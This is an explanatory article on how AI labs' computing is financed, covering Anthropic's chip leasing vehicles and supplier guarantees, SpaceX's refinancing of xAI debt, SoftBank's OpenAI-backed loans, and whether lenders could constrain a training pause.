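In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) that borrowed about $35 billion to buy chips for Anthropic, according to Hepp's Chicago Booth article. The chips are tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google uses for its own AI models. Apollo's financing arm owns the SPV, which leases the chips to Anthropic, so the debt stays off Anthropic's books. If Anthropic stops paying, the SPV can sell the chips, and Broadcom has promised to cover a shortfall on the senior debt.

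Shortly before the deal closed, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reported about $31 billion of senior notes in two classes and $4.5 billion of junior notes. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, later determined from other companies' filings that Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of the final $35 billion. Either the note sizes changed before closing or the guarantee does not cover a small part of the senior notes.

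Hepp calls the senior notes a claim on Broadcom's promise and the junior notes a claim on chips. In the example in the table below, the SPV owes $30 billion to senior lenders, all of it guaranteed, and $5 billion to junior lenders. The figures are rounded and ignore selling costs and anything Anthropic has already repaid.

| Chips sell for | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders get | Junior lenders get | Senior lenders get if Broadcom can't pay |
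|---|---|---|---|---|
| $35 billion | Nothing | $30 billion | $5 billion | $30 billion |
| $32 billion | Nothing | $30 billion | $2 billion | $30 billion |
| $20 billion | $10 billion | $30 billion | Nothing | $20 billion |
| $10 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion | Nothing | $10 billion |

Junior lenders lose everything once the chips have lost about 14% of their value, and they receive none of Broadcom's payment. Senior lenders lose money only if both the chips sell for too little to repay them and Broadcom cannot pay, which is why they accepted an interest rate close to Broadcom's own investment-grade rate.

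Anthropic has a strong reason to keep paying for these chips even if money is short. If it stopped, it would lose machines it needs to serve its customers, and its revenue would fall further.

### Is Broadcom's promise good when it is needed?

Hepp doubts that chip makers are reliable guarantors, and he thinks Broadcom's guarantee is weakest in the conditions that trigger it. If Anthropic stopped paying because demand for AI had fallen, the SPV's used chips would sell for little and Broadcom would owe a lot, just when it was selling fewer new chips. Hepp compares this to the companies that insured mortgage-linked bonds before 2008, which owed the most when the mortgage market was failing, and some of which could not pay.

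The comparison is fair about timing but probably understates Broadcom's financial strength. The bond insurers had little income apart from insurance premiums and had guaranteed many times their own capital. Broadcom also sells business software, including VMware, which customers would keep paying for in an AI slump.

Broadcom's loss would depend heavily on why Anthropic stopped paying. If Anthropic lost its customers to a rival while chips were still scarce, the SPV could sell or lease the TPUs to another company, and the guarantee might cost Broadcom very little. But TPUs are harder to resell or lease than Nvidia's chips. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA told Fortune that fewer companies can use them, which makes it riskier to count on a new tenant. Google, which runs its own models on TPUs, would be the obvious buyer, and having only one obvious buyer tends to lower the price.

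Broadcom has since made a larger promise. On 26 October, three banks and Blackstone agreed to finance a second leasing company, which will buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. If Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of what the leasing company still owes, Broadcom will pay the difference. For example, if the leasing company owed $60 billion and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $23.5 billion to bring the total to $43.5 billion, and the lenders would lose the remaining $16.5 billion.

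Broadcom's guarantee covers about 83% of the debt in the June deal but a smaller share in the October deal, so the October lenders are taking more of the risk on the chips themselves. Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion on the October deal, or $72 billion on both. It could also hold notes that Anthropic had issued to pay its rent. If Anthropic paid with $10 billion of notes over a year and then failed, Broadcom would own $10 billion of claims on a failed company and also owe the lenders their shortfall.

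Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, argues that Broadcom needs to offer such guarantees to compete with Nvidia, which also supports the financing of some large customers. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, thinks supplier guarantees may make each loan safer while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. Hepp makes a similar point. A lender who holds senior notes from both vehicles relies on the same company for both guarantees.

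### The Texas bridge loan

Google is the guarantor for a campus that Nexus Data Centers is building for Anthropic in Hubbard, Texas. In July 2026 a bank group led by Morgan Stanley was in advanced talks to lend about $15 billion, according to CNA's *Banks in talks to lend $15 billion for Anthropic data center*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. About $14 billion would be a *bridge loan*, a short loan that the borrower expects to repay with longer-term borrowing, and the rest would be a revolving credit facility. The campus will have its own 1.6-gigawatt gas-fired power plant.

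Anthropic signed four data center leases and agreements to buy the plant's electricity. Google agreed to guarantee billions of dollars of those payments if Anthropic defaulted, but only as much as the lenders needed to make the loan. In return, Google expected to receive about 20% of the project. The site will run on TPUs, which Anthropic planned to finance separately through Broadcom. The Texas banks therefore have a claim on the buildings and the power plant but, like JPMorgan at Abilene, probably not on the chips.

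Eagle Point, a private credit firm, is lending about $1.3 billion, according to Dina's *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center* (2026). Its loan ranks below the banks' loans, so it would lose its money before they lost any. Its initial plan, in September 2025, was to lend about $150 million against the land. The loan now equals nearly a tenth of the $14 billion Eagle Point manages, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic德州数据中心获13亿私募贷，规模一年翻近9倍* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

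The banks planned to refinance the loan with bonds as soon as Nexus had drawn it, according to Realtid's *Bankernas AI-larm*, a Swedish article that cites the Financial Times. According to the article, the bonds were likely to get a junk rating despite Google's backing, because Google's guarantee takes effect only when the data center is complete. Until then, investors bear the risk of delays and cost overruns.

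Suppose Nexus has drawn $8 billion from the banks and $1.3 billion from Eagle Point when Anthropic gets into trouble, and the half-built campus sells for $6 billion. The banks lose $2 billion, Eagle Point loses its entire $1.3 billion, and Google owes nothing. If Anthropic got into trouble a year after the campus opened, Google would have to pay its rent up to the limit of Google's guarantee. Lenders are therefore least protected during construction, which is also when a spending halt by other labs would make a replacement tenant hardest to find.

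Bloomberg's sources expected the bond sale late in 2026, around the same time as the fall in CoreWeave's and Oracle's debt. Banks were already trying to sell more than $50 billion of construction loans for Oracle's sites. In October, $5 billion of debt was offered for another Anthropic project, a site in Norway. It came with high interest rates and a provision about credit ratings, which DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, took as a sign that lenders were nervous.

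### What Anthropic has told investors about slowing down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The prospectus commits the company to less. thezvi, a newsletter about AI, concluded from it that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down alone, and that the other measures would have to apply to the whole industry. The newsletter also concluded that the core of the business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

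A lender could conclude from this that a long pause by Anthropic alone would damage the income it uses to pay rent, if Anthropic is right about its rivals.

On the day the shares began trading, Amodei went further than that reading of the prospectus. He wrote that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" until it was confident they were safe. He said the money from the share sale made it easier to resist business pressure. The amended prospectus also includes a possible change to the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for handling AI risks, that would require people to review some research and development decisions.

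Shareholders would find it hard to prevent a pause in training. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. None of this affects the lenders' contracts, and Anthropic would still owe Amazon $110 billion if the directors stopped training for the good of humanity.

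### How long could Anthropic pay through a training pause?

The published figures allow a rough estimate. It rests on these assumptions:

- Anthropic starts on 1 October 2026 with $237 billion, counting the November share sale.
- It pays $69.8 billion of commitments in the first year, the figure in the 2 November amendment. That filing put commitments up to the end of 2030 at $447.5 billion, so the remaining $377.7 billion comes to about $116 billion a year if it is spread evenly.
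- Other costs stay at $30 billion a year. Operating costs in the third quarter were about $17.5 billion, and computing accounted for $10 billion of that, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*.
- Anthropic signs no new contracts and borrows nothing.

| Revenue during the pause | Cash used in the first year | Cash used each year after that | Money runs out |
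|---|---|---|---|
| $68 billion a year (third-quarter pace) | $32 billion | $78 billion | Spring 2030 |
| $34 billion a year | $66 billion | $112 billion | Spring 2029 |
| None | $100 billion | $146 billion | Late summer 2028 |

Anthropic could pay its bills for almost two years with no revenue. A one-year training pause would therefore not put payments to any lender at risk, as long as the contracts contain no clause about pauses.

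The dates could be wrong by many months. Some of the $30 billion is paid in shares, which uses no cash, and paying Broadcom with notes could add about six months in the first case. Canceling the SpaceX agreements would also add time if the total includes them. But the estimate leaves out taxes and the $150 billion to $175 billion of possible extra payments, which could make the dates earlier.

During a pause, Anthropic might earn more than before for a few months, because it could move chips from training to serving customers. It told investors that customers wanted more computing than it could supply. According to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, at least two-thirds of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and its own use of Claude.

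That would last only until a rival released a clearly better model. Many of Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, and five of them provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At the third-quarter pace, losing those five would reduce annual revenue by about $17 billion.

The first row of the table would apply to a company that stopped growing without ever pausing. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, based on a reading of the whole October filing, similarly concludes that Anthropic will easily cover its commitments if revenue keeps growing fast but could struggle if demand is near its peak. By the estimate above, Anthropic would need revenue of about $146 billion a year from October 2027 to stop using up its cash. Two more quarters of growth at the third quarter's rate would be enough if other costs did not rise as well.

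## Labs that borrow themselves: xAI and OpenAI

Other companies owe most of the debt that finances Anthropic's computing. xAI, the lab that makes the Grok models, borrowed in its own name in 2025 at high cost. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and replaced those loans with cheaper ones. OpenAI has borrowed little from banks, but its partners have borrowed heavily on its behalf, and SoftBank, one of its largest investors, has borrowed to buy OpenAI shares.

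### What a lender can ask of a lab

When the lab itself borrows, it makes promises directly to the lender, and its own decisions can break them. Loan agreements commonly include terms like these:

- **Financial covenants** set limits on a company's figures, such as a minimum cash balance. A lab that stopped training and lost customers to a rival might run too low on cash.
- **Negative covenants** forbid certain actions without the lenders' consent, such as selling a major business. Example: a lab that gave up AI models for good and became a property company would probably need consent.
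- **Conditions for drawing money** let a bank refuse to lend more if the borrower's prospects have become much worse. Example: a lab with an unused $4 billion credit line announces an indefinite pause and asks for $1 billion, and the bank says no.

A temporary training pause would not normally break any of these immediately. If it did, the lenders might waive the breach. When SpaceX took out a large new loan in March 2026, the banks behind its existing, undrawn $1.5 billion credit line waived certain defaults and changed some covenants to match the new loan, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share sale.

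### What xAI borrowed in 2025

xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in March 2025 and borrowed another $5 billion that June, according to Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt*. The xAI debt consisted of a fixed-rate loan, a floating-rate loan and secured notes paying 12.5%. Interest on the floating-rate loan was 7 percentage points above a benchmark rate, and demand was modest even by the standards of junk debt, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk’s debt costs*.

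Interest on $5 billion at 12.5% is $625 million a year. xAI and X together had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $6.4 billion, so the interest effectively came from investors' money. The noteholders had a claim on pledged assets if that money ran out. A long training pause might have been dangerous for xAI at that time because it could have discouraged investors.

xAI also leased chips and other equipment from Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm. SpaceX recorded the lease as a $4.5 billion liability, according to GMT8 Press' *SpaceX's debt grew by nearly two-thirds last year* (2026). That is about half of the increase in the combined company's debt in 2025, from $14 billion to about $23 billion.

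Unlike Meta in its arrangement at Hyperion, SpaceX counts the money from the lease as its own debt. SpaceX's accounts include about $9 billion of "other financings", some of them *failed sale-leasebacks* of AI equipment. In a sale-leaseback, a company sells an asset and rents it back from the buyer. The sale "fails" for accounting purposes if the seller keeps too much control, for example through an option to buy the asset back cheaply. If xAI sold chips to a fund for $100 million and rented them back on such terms, it would keep the chips on its balance sheet and report the $100 million as a loan.

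A lessor that owns the chips can usually take them back if the rent stops, however the lease is accounted for. Valor might be more patient than most lessors. Its founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board and controls about 4% of the company through various funds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gracias’ Valor Stands to Pocket Billions From SpaceX IPO* (2026). That stake was worth about $70 billion at the $1.75 trillion valuation expected before the share sale, far more than the lease. Any outside lenders to Valor's leasing vehicle would not have this reason to be patient.

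### How SpaceX replaced the debt

In March 2026, SpaceX took out a $20 billion bridge loan and used it to repay xAI's notes and loans, along with two loans left over from Musk's purchase of Twitter. In June it sold $25 billion of bonds to repay the bridge loan. Investors ordered as much as $89 billion of them, according to NDTV's *SpaceX Sells $25 Billion In Bonds To Cut Elon Musk's Interest Burden*.

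| Debt | Amount | Interest | What lenders can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's notes and loans, June 2025 (repaid) | $5 billion | 12.5% on the notes | Pledged assets, for the notes |
| Bridge loan, March 2026 (repaid) | $20 billion | 4.58% at the end of March | SpaceX's general assets, with guarantees from X and xAI subsidiaries |
| Bonds due 2031–2056 | $25 billion | 5.35% to 6.65% | SpaceX's general assets |
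| Chip debt, October 2026 | $40 billion | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

X and xAI would have paid about $1.8 billion in interest in 2026 on $17.5 billion of debt, or just over 10%. SpaceX pays about $1.5 billion a year on $25 billion, or 6%. Lenders could now rely on SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet service and rocket launches, though Grok was no more profitable than before.

The new bondholders gave up collateral in exchange, so they have no first claim on any chips. The merger also exposed Starlink's income to xAI's spending. Ross Pamphilon, an investor at Impax Asset Management, thinks SpaceX's credit depends on Starlink's growth and on whether the AI business can support itself before it runs out of equity.

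### Would a training pause break SpaceX's covenants?

The bridge loan's only ongoing financial covenant capped SpaceX's debt, minus 85% of its unrestricted cash, at 3.75 times its EBITDA (income before interest, tax and depreciation). The credit line, which SpaceX has since increased to $5 billion, has a similar limit and runs until 2031.

SpaceX's published figures for March 2026 allow a rough calculation, although the loan's definition of EBITDA may differ:

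1. SpaceX had $29.1 billion of debt and $15.9 billion of cash.
2. Subtracting 85% of the cash, or $13.5 billion, leaves about $15.7 billion.
3. Adjusted EBITDA over the previous 12 months was about $6 billion.
4. The ratio was therefore about 2.6, below the limit of 3.75.

SpaceX would have broken the covenant if its EBITDA had fallen by about 30%, but a training pause would probably have raised EBITDA, at least until customers started leaving. The AI business lost $609 million in the first quarter on the same adjusted measure, and much of a lab's training spending counts as a running cost, which lowers EBITDA.

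The covenant is even less of a constraint now. SpaceX held about $90 billion of cash and securities at the end of September, according to Teslarati's *SpaceX delivers blockbuster Q3 results as Super Intelligence segment booms* (2026). Its cash exceeded its debt and leases by $51 billion, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)*.

The bridge loan also restricted changes in the nature of SpaceX's business. Pausing work on Grok would be unlikely to violate that restriction, since SpaceX would still launch rockets, sell internet service and rent out chips. SpaceX told investors in the prospectus that if it needed less capacity than expected, it might reduce its data center spending and move the money to other businesses.

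A pause might bring in money at first. SpaceX owns its largest data centers, so it can rent out chips it isn't using for Grok, as it already does on a large scale. The AI business had third-quarter revenue of $7.56 billion and adjusted EBITDA of $5 billion, largely because of new computing contracts.

Those contracts make SpaceX dependent on other labs. One customer, apparently Anthropic, provided 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. SpaceX warned in its prospectus that some computing customers might not be "cash flow positive" and might rely on outside money to pay it. SpaceX's bondholders could therefore lose more from a halt at Anthropic than from one at xAI.

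### The $40 billion for chips

SpaceX planned to spend $35 billion to $40 billion on equipment and buildings in the fourth quarter of 2026, and it plans to add 10 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2027. Hargreaves Lansdown estimates that each gigawatt costs $30 billion to $50 billion, or $300 billion to $500 billion in total. It expects SpaceX to need more cash within six months.

In October SpaceX negotiated $40 billion of debt to buy chips. *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) reported on 22 October that the deal had become more expensive as investors grew more nervous about AI. Three days later Musk announced that it had closed. He said SpaceX could borrow because "we're investment grade and have Starlink & launch revenue" (The Vanguard USA, *Musk*, 2026). He described the debt as mostly callable, meaning SpaceX can repay it early,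 and expected the chips to arrive in the first half of 2027.

Musk did not disclose the lenders, the interest rate, the maturity, or whether SpaceX or an SPV had borrowed the money. If SpaceX borrowed it and the debt is unsecured, the lenders rank alongside its bondholders. If an SPV borrowed and leases the chips to SpaceX, its lenders have the chips and the rent as security, plus any guarantee from SpaceX. An SPV could also keep the debt off SpaceX's balance sheet if the lease met the accounting tests that the earlier sale-leasebacks failed.

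SpaceX could probably pay the interest without any AI income. Its other businesses produced about $3.8 billion of adjusted EBITDA in the third quarter, or about $15 billion a year. Interest on the June bonds is $1.5 billion a year, and interest on the chip debt would be $3.2 billion a year at an assumed 8%. But $15 billion would cover only a small part of what SpaceX plans to spend on expansion.

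### Why OpenAI has borrowed so little

OpenAI's direct bank debt is small for a company of its size. In July 2026, Bank of America gave it a $520 million credit line, the bank's first loan to the lab. That made the bank one of OpenAI's largest lenders, according to CNA's *BofA extends first $520 million loan to OpenAI ahead of IPO*. Ten credit lines of that size would total only $5.2 billion. OpenAI has not published the covenants in its credit agreements.

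xAI's loans show why a lab that loses money would rather have someone else borrow. The floating-rate loan cost xAI 7 percentage points over its benchmark rate, while the banks lent $38 billion for Vantage's two campuses at 2.5 points over SOFR because Oracle had promised to pay the rent. If OpenAI had borrowed that sum itself on xAI's terms, it would have paid about $1.7 billion a year more in interest. It pays for some of the partners' borrowing through its computing fees, but it doesn't owe the banks anything if a building is late or loses value.

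Banks also have reason to keep their loans to OpenAI small. Suppose OpenAI failed with $42 billion of assets, owing its banks $5 billion and its suppliers $100 billion. If every creditor ranked equally, each would get 40 cents on the dollar, and the banks would lose $3 billion. A bank can accept that risk on a small loan if it hopes to earn fees from OpenAI's share sale. Bank of America was seeking a role in that sale and would probably not call in a $520 million loan over a temporary pause.

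The Financial Times' count of the partners' debt, $96 billion in all, is now a year old. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI’s partners are carrying $96 billion in debt*, gives the breakdown:

- $30 billion borrowed by SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave
- $28 billion in loans connected with Blue Owl and Crusoe
- $38 billion for the Vantage campuses, still under negotiation at the time.

The last two items match the $66 billion of loans for Abilene, New Mexico and the Vantage campuses. SoftBank has since arranged about $73 billion of loans and other debt in 2026, which would bring the total to about $139 billion, excluding Oracle's and CoreWeave's borrowing. Some of SoftBank's later debt may have replaced earlier loans, so the total could be lower.

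Nvidia was considering a guarantee for a $250 billion loan to build another OpenAI campus, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026). That loan would be more than two and a half times the total from 2025.

### Revenue, commitments and a delayed listing

OpenAI can keep its own debt low only if customers and investors give it enough money to pay its partners. In late 2025 it had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing and energy, and it expected about $20 billion in revenue for the year. HSBC estimated that OpenAI would need another $207 billion in funding even if its revenue passed $200 billion by 2030.

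Revenue has grown very fast since then, but reports differ on how fast. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in late September 2026 that annual recurring revenue (recent subscription and usage income scaled up to a full year) was near $70 billion. In October, another report put revenue $20 billion lower than OpenAI had signalled. If both used the same measure, revenue was about $50 billion. Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply* describes the episode as confusion over OpenAI's projections, so the reports may have used different measures.

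If the $1.4 trillion figure for OpenAI's commitments is still accurate and the total falls due evenly over ten years, OpenAI owes about $140 billion a year. Revenue of $70 billion would cover half of that, and $50 billion just over a third, before any other costs. OpenAI's total commitments are 20 to 28 times its annual revenue. Anthropic's, at $900.9 billion, are about 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter pace.

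OpenAI filed confidentially for a share listing in June 2026, aiming for a valuation of more than $1 trillion, but has since delayed it. SpaceX raised $75 billion from its listing, and Anthropic raised about $79 billion. A similar sum would cover roughly half a year of OpenAI's commitments under the ten-year assumption. Until OpenAI lists, it has to raise that money privately, and lenders to Oracle and CoreWeave can't check its accounts the way they can Anthropic's.

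### SoftBank's loans

SoftBank first invested $500 million in OpenAI in 2024. It put in $30 billion more the next year and completed another $30 billion investment on 1 October 2026. To pay for this, it sold most of its shares in Nvidia and the phone company T-Mobile and borrowed against its stake in the chip designer Arm, as The Business Times reported. Its main borrowings of 2026 were:

| Debt | Amount | Known terms |
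|---|---|---|
| Bridge loan, March | $40 billion | Mainly for investments in OpenAI |
| Margin loan | $10 billion | Two years, with OpenAI shares as collateral and a SoftBank guarantee |
| Bank loan, September | $11.9 billion | Two years, from about 20 banks |
| Debt sale, September | $11 billion | Interest of nearly 10% |

A *margin loan* is a loan against shares that requires the borrower to provide more money if the shares lose value. In May, SoftBank cut its planned OpenAI-backed margin loan from $10 billion to $6 billion because some lenders were uncomfortable valuing a private company, according to The Decoder's *SoftBank reportedly slashes OpenAI-backed loan from $10 billion to $6 billion*. It then offered a corporate guarantee and got the full $10 billion from lenders including Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with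 a new sweetener for lenders*.

SoftBank may have to post cash or repay its margin loan early if OpenAI's preferred shares fall sharply in value, according to Mint's *SoftBank secures $10 billion margin loan backed by OpenAI stake*. The exact thresholds are not public. In a hypothetical example, SoftBank borrows $10 billion against shares worth $25 billion, or 40% of the collateral's value. If the shares fall enough to push that ratio above 60%, SoftBank has to bring it back to 40%.

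1. OpenAI announces a long training pause and keeps paying all its suppliers.
2. New investors value the company 40% lower, so SoftBank's collateral is worth $15 billion.
3. The loan is now 67% of the collateral's value, above the limit.
4. SoftBank has to reduce the loan to $6 billion, so it must find $4 billion quickly.

A training pause at OpenAI could therefore force SoftBank to make a payment on this loan even if OpenAI had not missed any payments of its own. SoftBank might sell Arm shares to raise the cash, but Arm's share price would probably be falling too if investors were selling shares in AI companies. Lenders with loans secured by SoftBank's Arm stake might then ask for more money as well.

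The guarantee gives the margin lenders a claim on SoftBank. Without it, they could seize only the OpenAI shares, and if OpenAI failed, shareholders would be paid after all its creditors, including Oracle, CoreWeave and its banks.

Alex Clavel, who runs SoftBank's Vision Funds, told The New York Times that the group's debt had not grown as a percentage of its assets because the assets had "increased significantly". That is reassuring only while OpenAI's valuation holds up, because OpenAI is now one of SoftBank's largest assets. By October, a year's insurance on $1 million of SoftBank's debt cost more than $40,000, up from less than $27,000 at the start of 2026. Assuming the same 60% loss in a default, that price implies about a 6.7% chance of default a year.

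Because the listing is delayed, SoftBank can't easily sell OpenAI shares to repay its loans. Both two-year loans come due in 2028. But a listing would give the margin lenders a daily price for the shares, and a bad week in the stock market might be enough for them to demand cash.

### Which lab could pause without asking a lender?

SpaceX's published debt terms would let it stop training Grok without asking anyone's permission. Its main covenant limits debt, it has plenty of cash, and its other businesses can pay the interest. Musk was due to hold about 82% of the shareholder votes after the listing, so other shareholders could not stop him. The main uncertainty is the $40 billion chip debt, whose terms are not public.

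xAI on its own would have been in a weaker position in 2025. Even if its loan agreements allowed a pause, it needed new investment to keep paying 12.5% interest, and a pause could have cost it that investment.

OpenAI probably does not need its banks' permission for a short pause, although its unpublished covenants could include a minimum cash balance. If a covenant prevented a pause, OpenAI could repay the loan. SoftBank's $30 billion investment in 2026 was more than 50 times Bank of America's credit line.

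A long pause would be harder for OpenAI because it still depends on new money from investors, and SoftBank's ability to provide more depends on its own lenders. Those lenders have no say over whether OpenAI trains a model, but SoftBank might have to negotiate with them soon after OpenAI paused.

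## Government guarantees and the 2025 dispute over OpenAI

OpenAI's partners could borrow more cheaply if the US government guaranteed their loans. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, publicly suggested that the government might do this. OpenAI and the White House rejected the idea within two days, but OpenAI had already asked in writing for other kinds of public support.

### The letter that came first

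On 27 October, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lehane (2025) focused mainly on electricity. China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the US only 51, so he wanted a national target of adding 100 gigawatts a year. He also asked for two kinds of financial support.

One was a wider Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a tax credit that pays back part of the cost of building chip factories in the US. Lehane wanted it to also cover AI servers, AI data centers and grid parts such as transformers. The credit is worth 35%, and extending it would take an act of Congress, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025).

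The other was grants, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers, including makers of transformers, copper and chip inputs. Lehane named two existing sources of money, the Defense Production Act and the Energy Department's Loan Programs Office. He did not ask for guarantees on OpenAI's own data centers.

### Three days in November

On 5 November Friar told a Wall Street Journal interviewer that OpenAI was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments to help finance chips. By government help she meant "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", according to the transcript in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm* (2025). She said a guarantee would lower the cost of borrowing and let a company borrow more against the same equity. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she said "Exactly",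 but added that nothing was under way.

That night she posted a correction, writing that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" (quoted in Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*).

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He said the US had at least five major companies building frontier models, and if one failed, others would take its place. According to a wire report on WMBD Radio, he offered to make permitting and power generation easier instead.

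Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted a statement the same day saying that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters" and that "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail" (CIOL, 2025). He said the company had discussed guarantees only for US chip factories. OpenAI had not formally applied for any, according to Reuters' *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers* (2025).

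Business Day (2025) reported that on Friday Altman defended the request for a wider tax credit, which he called "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI". US officials, speaking anonymously, told Bloomberg that a backstop for AI companies was not under consideration.

### What OpenAI asked for and what it denied

| Support | Who would receive it | OpenAI's position in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
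| Tax credit for AI data centers and servers | Companies that build them | Asked for it |
| Loans, grants and guarantees for industrial suppliers | Makers of grid parts, metals and chip inputs | Asked for them |
| Guarantees for US chip factories | Chip makers | Discussed them, made no formal application |
| Computing capacity that the government buys or owns | The government | Altman favored it |
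| Guarantees for OpenAI's data centers | OpenAI's partners and their lenders | Friar raised the idea, then she and Altman ruled it out |

Altman's denial is consistent with the October letter, but the tax credit would have lowered the cost of the same data centers in another way. OpenAI had asked for more in March 2025, when it proposed in a letter "[t]ax credits, loans, and other vehicles" for companies building AI infrastructure (quoted in Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests*, 2026).

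Lehane had requested Defense Production Act guarantees or grants for manufacturers. Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, overstated this request in her 18 November letter to the White House, where she wrote that OpenAI wanted support that could prop up its commercial data centers (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She was right that the tax credit would have gone to data centers. She also asked whether officials had planned an "explicit or implicit" backstop for any AI company. The White House had not replied by the end of January.

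An implicit backstop is an expectation among lenders that the government would step in, even though it has promised nothing. Before 2008, investors expected the government to rescue the US mortgage company Fannie Mae if it got into trouble, and it did. Sacks gave AI lenders some reason to hope for similar help. Weeks after ruling out a bailout, he wrote that AI investment accounted for half of US economic growth and that "A reversal would risk recession", according to Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. The two statements are consistent if he was willing to let one lab fail but not to let the whole industry shrink.

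Bond prices suggest that investors do not expect the government to rescue everyone. CoreWeave's bonds yielded 18% in November 2026, and buyers who expected the government to save its bondholders would not have demanded such a high yield.

### How a loan guarantee works

Under a federal loan guarantee, the government repays some or all of the debt only if the borrower defaults. Because the lender takes less risk, it charges less interest and is willing to lend a larger share of the project's cost.

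In a hypothetical example, a developer builds a campus for $10 billion. Later its tenant stops paying, the developer defaults before repaying any principal, and the campus sells for $5 billion.

| | No guarantee | Full guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Owners put in | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| Loan | $7 billion | $9 billion |
| Interest rate | 9% | 5.5% |
| Interest per year | $630 million | $495 million |
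| Owners' loss after the default | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| Lenders' loss | $2 billion | Nothing |
| Government's loss | Nothing | $4 billion |

With the guarantee, the developer borrows $2 billion more and pays $135 million less a year. The assumed 3.5-percentage-point gap between the two rates is smaller than the 4.5-point gap between xAI's floating-rate loan and the Vantage loans.

The loss on the campus is $5 billion in both cases, but the guarantee moves most of it to taxpayers. If the chance of this default were 4% a year, the guarantee would cost the government an average of $160 million a year. If the government charged the developer a fee of that size, the developer would pay about 7.3% a year in interest and fees, still less than 9%. Without a fee, the $160 million is a subsidy that would probably go unnoticed until a default.

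Friar's remark was about chips, the part of a data center that lenders trust least as collateral. She said at the same conference that financing would be much easier if chips stayed useful for six or seven years, according to Cafetech in English's *Has OpenAI become too big to fail ?*. With a guarantee, how long chips last would matter far less to a lender, because the government would bear the loss if they aged faster.

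Nvidia has since made a promise of this kind to OpenAI's landlord, agreeing in August 2026 to guarantee up to $105 billion for OpenAI's Ohio campus. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so the developer could borrow on better terms with Nvidia guaranteeing the lease, according to Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch (2026), in *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing*.

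### Other kinds of public money

A tax credit costs the government money at once, whether or not the project succeeds. If the 35% credit covered $10 billion of spending on a data center, it would be worth $3.5 billion to the owner. A lender would benefit because the owner would need to borrow less, but would still lose money if the tenant left and the building sold for too little to repay the loan.

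Government purchases give a data center another customer. Altman suggested that governments might buy large amounts of computing power and decide how to use it, or build their own national reserve. *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) counts the many contracts the Trump administration has given AI companies among its giveaways to the industry. A lender could rely on such income only if the government had committed to buy for the life of the loan.

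A government equity stake makes the public a part owner. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that would give the government 50% of AI companies. According to Ma (2026), Donald Trump hinted that he liked the idea of stakes in the leading ones, while Sacks, who had left the White House by then, opposed it. In November 2026, Trump also raised the idea of a stake in Nvidia.

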